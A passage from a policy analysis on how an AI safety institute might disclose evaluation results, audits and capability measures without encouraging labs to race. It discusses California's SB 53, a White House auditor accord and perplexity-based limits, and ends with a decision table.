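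California's reports on internal models are especially important because a lab can build a hidden lead with models it hasn't released. An official who read the reports could sometimes tell that a lab was pulling ahead. But they describe risk rather than progress, and the law provides no way to assure a rival that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace. The reports therefore can't sustain restraint that depends on each firm quickly noticing a breach.

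From 2027, California must also publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. With so few large developers, leaving out names may not hide much. If the state publishes a total of three incidents and one lab reported all three, that lab learns that its competitors reported none.

The scope of the law could be a bigger weakness. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A developer may not have to publish a risk report for a model below the threshold, though it may choose to. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so its rules are more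 likely to cover such models. A regulator that wants to know which developers lead needs to base reporting duties on tested capability as well as computing power.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee receive the reports. The accord creates no new legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

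The companies later agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The stated aim is again public trust. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

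The accord sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board, so competitors may learn only that each company has hired an auditor. If careful and careless companies both hire one by the deadline, competitors can't use that fact to tell them apart. A lab that thought there was a 50% chance that its rival's controls worked would still think so after the rival hired an auditor.

A published verdict would be more useful. If an auditor passed 95% of companies with working controls and 30% of the others, a pass would raise the lab's belief that a rival's controls work from 50% to 76%. Because the verdict concerns conduct, it could reassure a lab that copies its rivals' behavior, and it would not reveal who is ahead. It would also suit the models in which firms hold back only if they trust each other to do so.

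A company might shop for a lenient auditor. If careless companies could pass 80% of the time, the same verdict would raise the belief to only 54%. An institute could reduce that risk by approving the auditors, setting a common test and publishing every company's verdict on the same day. Publishing the verdicts together also prevents labs from drawing conclusions about a company just because its audit is late.

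### A warning that names no algorithm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects parts of the internet. They had informed the US government first. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* states that the public faces no immediate threat, that newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected, and that both companies will switch to those standards by mid-2027. It does not identify any algorithm or give any method.

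The order of disclosure gave some defenders a head start. The Record, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the Americans, then confirmed that the discovery was genuine. Its confirmation made the warning credible without publishing the evidence, because it was an outside body with access to that evidence.

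Most defenders can act on so little detail because they already know the remedy, which is to replace the old standards no matter which algorithm is weak. If the remedy depended on the specific flaw, as it does with most software bugs, such a vague warning would frighten people without helping them.

The statement gives the two companies evidence that they are evenly matched in one kind of research. In a race where each company chooses its safety level only once, that evidence would encourage rushing. It matters less between companies that are in contact and can respond to each other, and these two avoided revealing who was first by announcing their findings together. The statement also proves to every other lab that the result is achievable, which may redirect research as the Navier–Stokes rumour did.

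Keeping the algorithm secret makes the search harder, but outsiders soon began to narrow it. Bloomingbit, in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), relayed a newspaper report that one standard common in online finance was safe, and also reported a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin. An institute that plans a vague warning should decide beforehand which questions it will answer, because attackers can use each denial about one algorithm to focus on the others, and each refusal to comment can unsettle people who have nothing to fear.

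### A shared measure of capability

The proposals closest to the regulator's problem come from AI companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. As a yardstick they offered *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text and was suggested by their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model that typically gives the next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity.

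Kaplan replied four days later by publishing Anthropic's figures on this measure and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

If every lab published its perplexity, each would know how it compared with the others. The race models suggest that labs with equal figures would rush if they could not respond to each other in time, but might hold back together if they could. A shared measure should therefore come with frequent checks and an agreed response to any breach, because on its own it would only rank the labs.

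Kaplan's objection is more serious here than for an ordinary benchmark. If reinforcement learning makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity, a lab can stay within the limit and still build a hidden lead. Its competitors would see full compliance until it released the model, so the effect is the same as a long delay in detecting a breach.

An institute could reduce this problem by testing internal models on text and tasks that no lab has seen, and announcing only whether each lab is within the agreed limit. Competitors would not learn how far below the limit each lab was. The institute would need to use several measures, including some of long practical tasks, and promise to revise them as training methods change. A lab could still complain that it couldn't check a secret test, as critics of CAISI do, so a second evaluator should have access to the test.

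So far, only Anthropic has disclosed its figures in the exchange. Its competitors can see how their own models compare, but Anthropic can't do the same until they respond. If leading companies rush when they think a rival is close, an institute would do better to collect every company's figures first and then apply a rule that all the companies have accepted.

### Defenders, buyers, legislators and voters

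A regime that minimised rushing might leave everyone else badly informed. In the one-lab example, A rushes 60% of the time under full publication but only 33% of the time under a pass mark of 33. Let H be the harm from one case of rushing and V the value of exact scores to all other audiences. Full publication is then better only if V is greater than 0.27H. If a confidential channel can deliver 80% of that value to the people who need it, publication adds only the remaining 20%, so V would have to exceed 1.33H.

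A confidential channel is more likely to leak as it gains recipients. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the scores before A acts, the chance of a leak is 10% with ten recipients and 39% with 50. Since A behaves after a leak as it would under full publication, the overall rate of rushing rises from 33% to 36% with ten recipients and to 44% with 50. An institute should therefore give most recipients only what they need for their own work.

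*Defenders* need to know the nature of the danger, the remedy and the time available, but rarely which lab is ahead. Delay harms them more than vagueness does. AISI's Zero Energy results appeared 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a delay that would use up nearly three-quarters of a four-month preparation window. OpenAI's warning at launch made up for some of this, but an institute can't rely on every developer to give one.

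Named results matter more to buyers, who have to choose between products. CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Facts like these help a customer decide without revealing much about the frontier. Naming the results also lets buyers reward a lab with strong safeguards, which they can't do with anonymous findings such as AISI's 40-fold difference. But a lab that expects a bad review may refuse to cooperate with voluntary tests, so an institute without legal powers may have to limit named results to models it can buy or download like anyone else.

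*Legislators* need to know when to change the law, and a pass mark can hide that from them. Confidential briefings would help, if the institute limits how many people attend. It should also expect legislators to act on what they hear. A briefing about a narrow gap may lead to safety rules or to more money for the race, and the institute can't control which.

Secrecy is hardest to justify to *voters*, because they can't use a confidential channel. The British government's reasons for publishing the Trends Report apply most strongly to voters. Trends in capability, incidents and the strength of safeguards give them most of what they need to judge a government's policy, and an institute can publish these without ranking unreleased models. It can also publish its disclosure rule and an overseer's finding that it followed it.

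### A decision table

An institute can use the table below once it has identified the most likely cause of rushing and made its rule credible. The pass marks refer to the invented examples, where the gap runs from 0 to 100 and counts as narrow below 60.

| What the institute holds | Tell the public | Tell others in confidence | Choose differently if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for a released model | Named scores, costs and limits of the test | Details that would help attackers, to the developer and defenders | Only the institute can run the test and the result would reveal a new lead |
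| The gap between unreleased models, when a leader rushes because it looks narrow | Whether the lead has reached a mark fixed in advance, such as 33 | Exact scores, to an overseer | Public benchmarks already show the gap accurately, or labs may expect each other to rush, which calls for a mark of about 47 |
| The same gap, when a laggard rushes because it looks wide | Nothing, whatever the result | Exact scores, to an overseer | The laggard already thinks it is far behind and good news could calm it |
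| The same gap, when labs rush because they are unsure | Full results, promptly | Technical details, to the overseer only | Labs turn out to rush once they are sure |
| The same gap, when the cause is unknown | Full results to limit the largest regret, or a mark of about 47 to limit the worst case | Exact scores, to an overseer | Research makes one cause much likelier than the others |
| A dangerous capability | A warning with the remedy and no ranking | Full details, to government and defenders first | Attackers already have the capability, so everyone needs the details |
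| A pause, or compliance with an agreed pace | The lab's name, the date and how the institute checked | Test scores, to the overseer | The pause would itself reveal that the lab had reached a danger threshold |
| Audits of safety controls | A verdict on every lab, on the same day | Full audit reports, to the board and the institute | Labs can choose their own auditor or test, so a pass means little |
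| Trends across the industry | Averages over many labs, and incident totals | Each lab's own results, to that lab | So few labs take part that each can work out the others' results |
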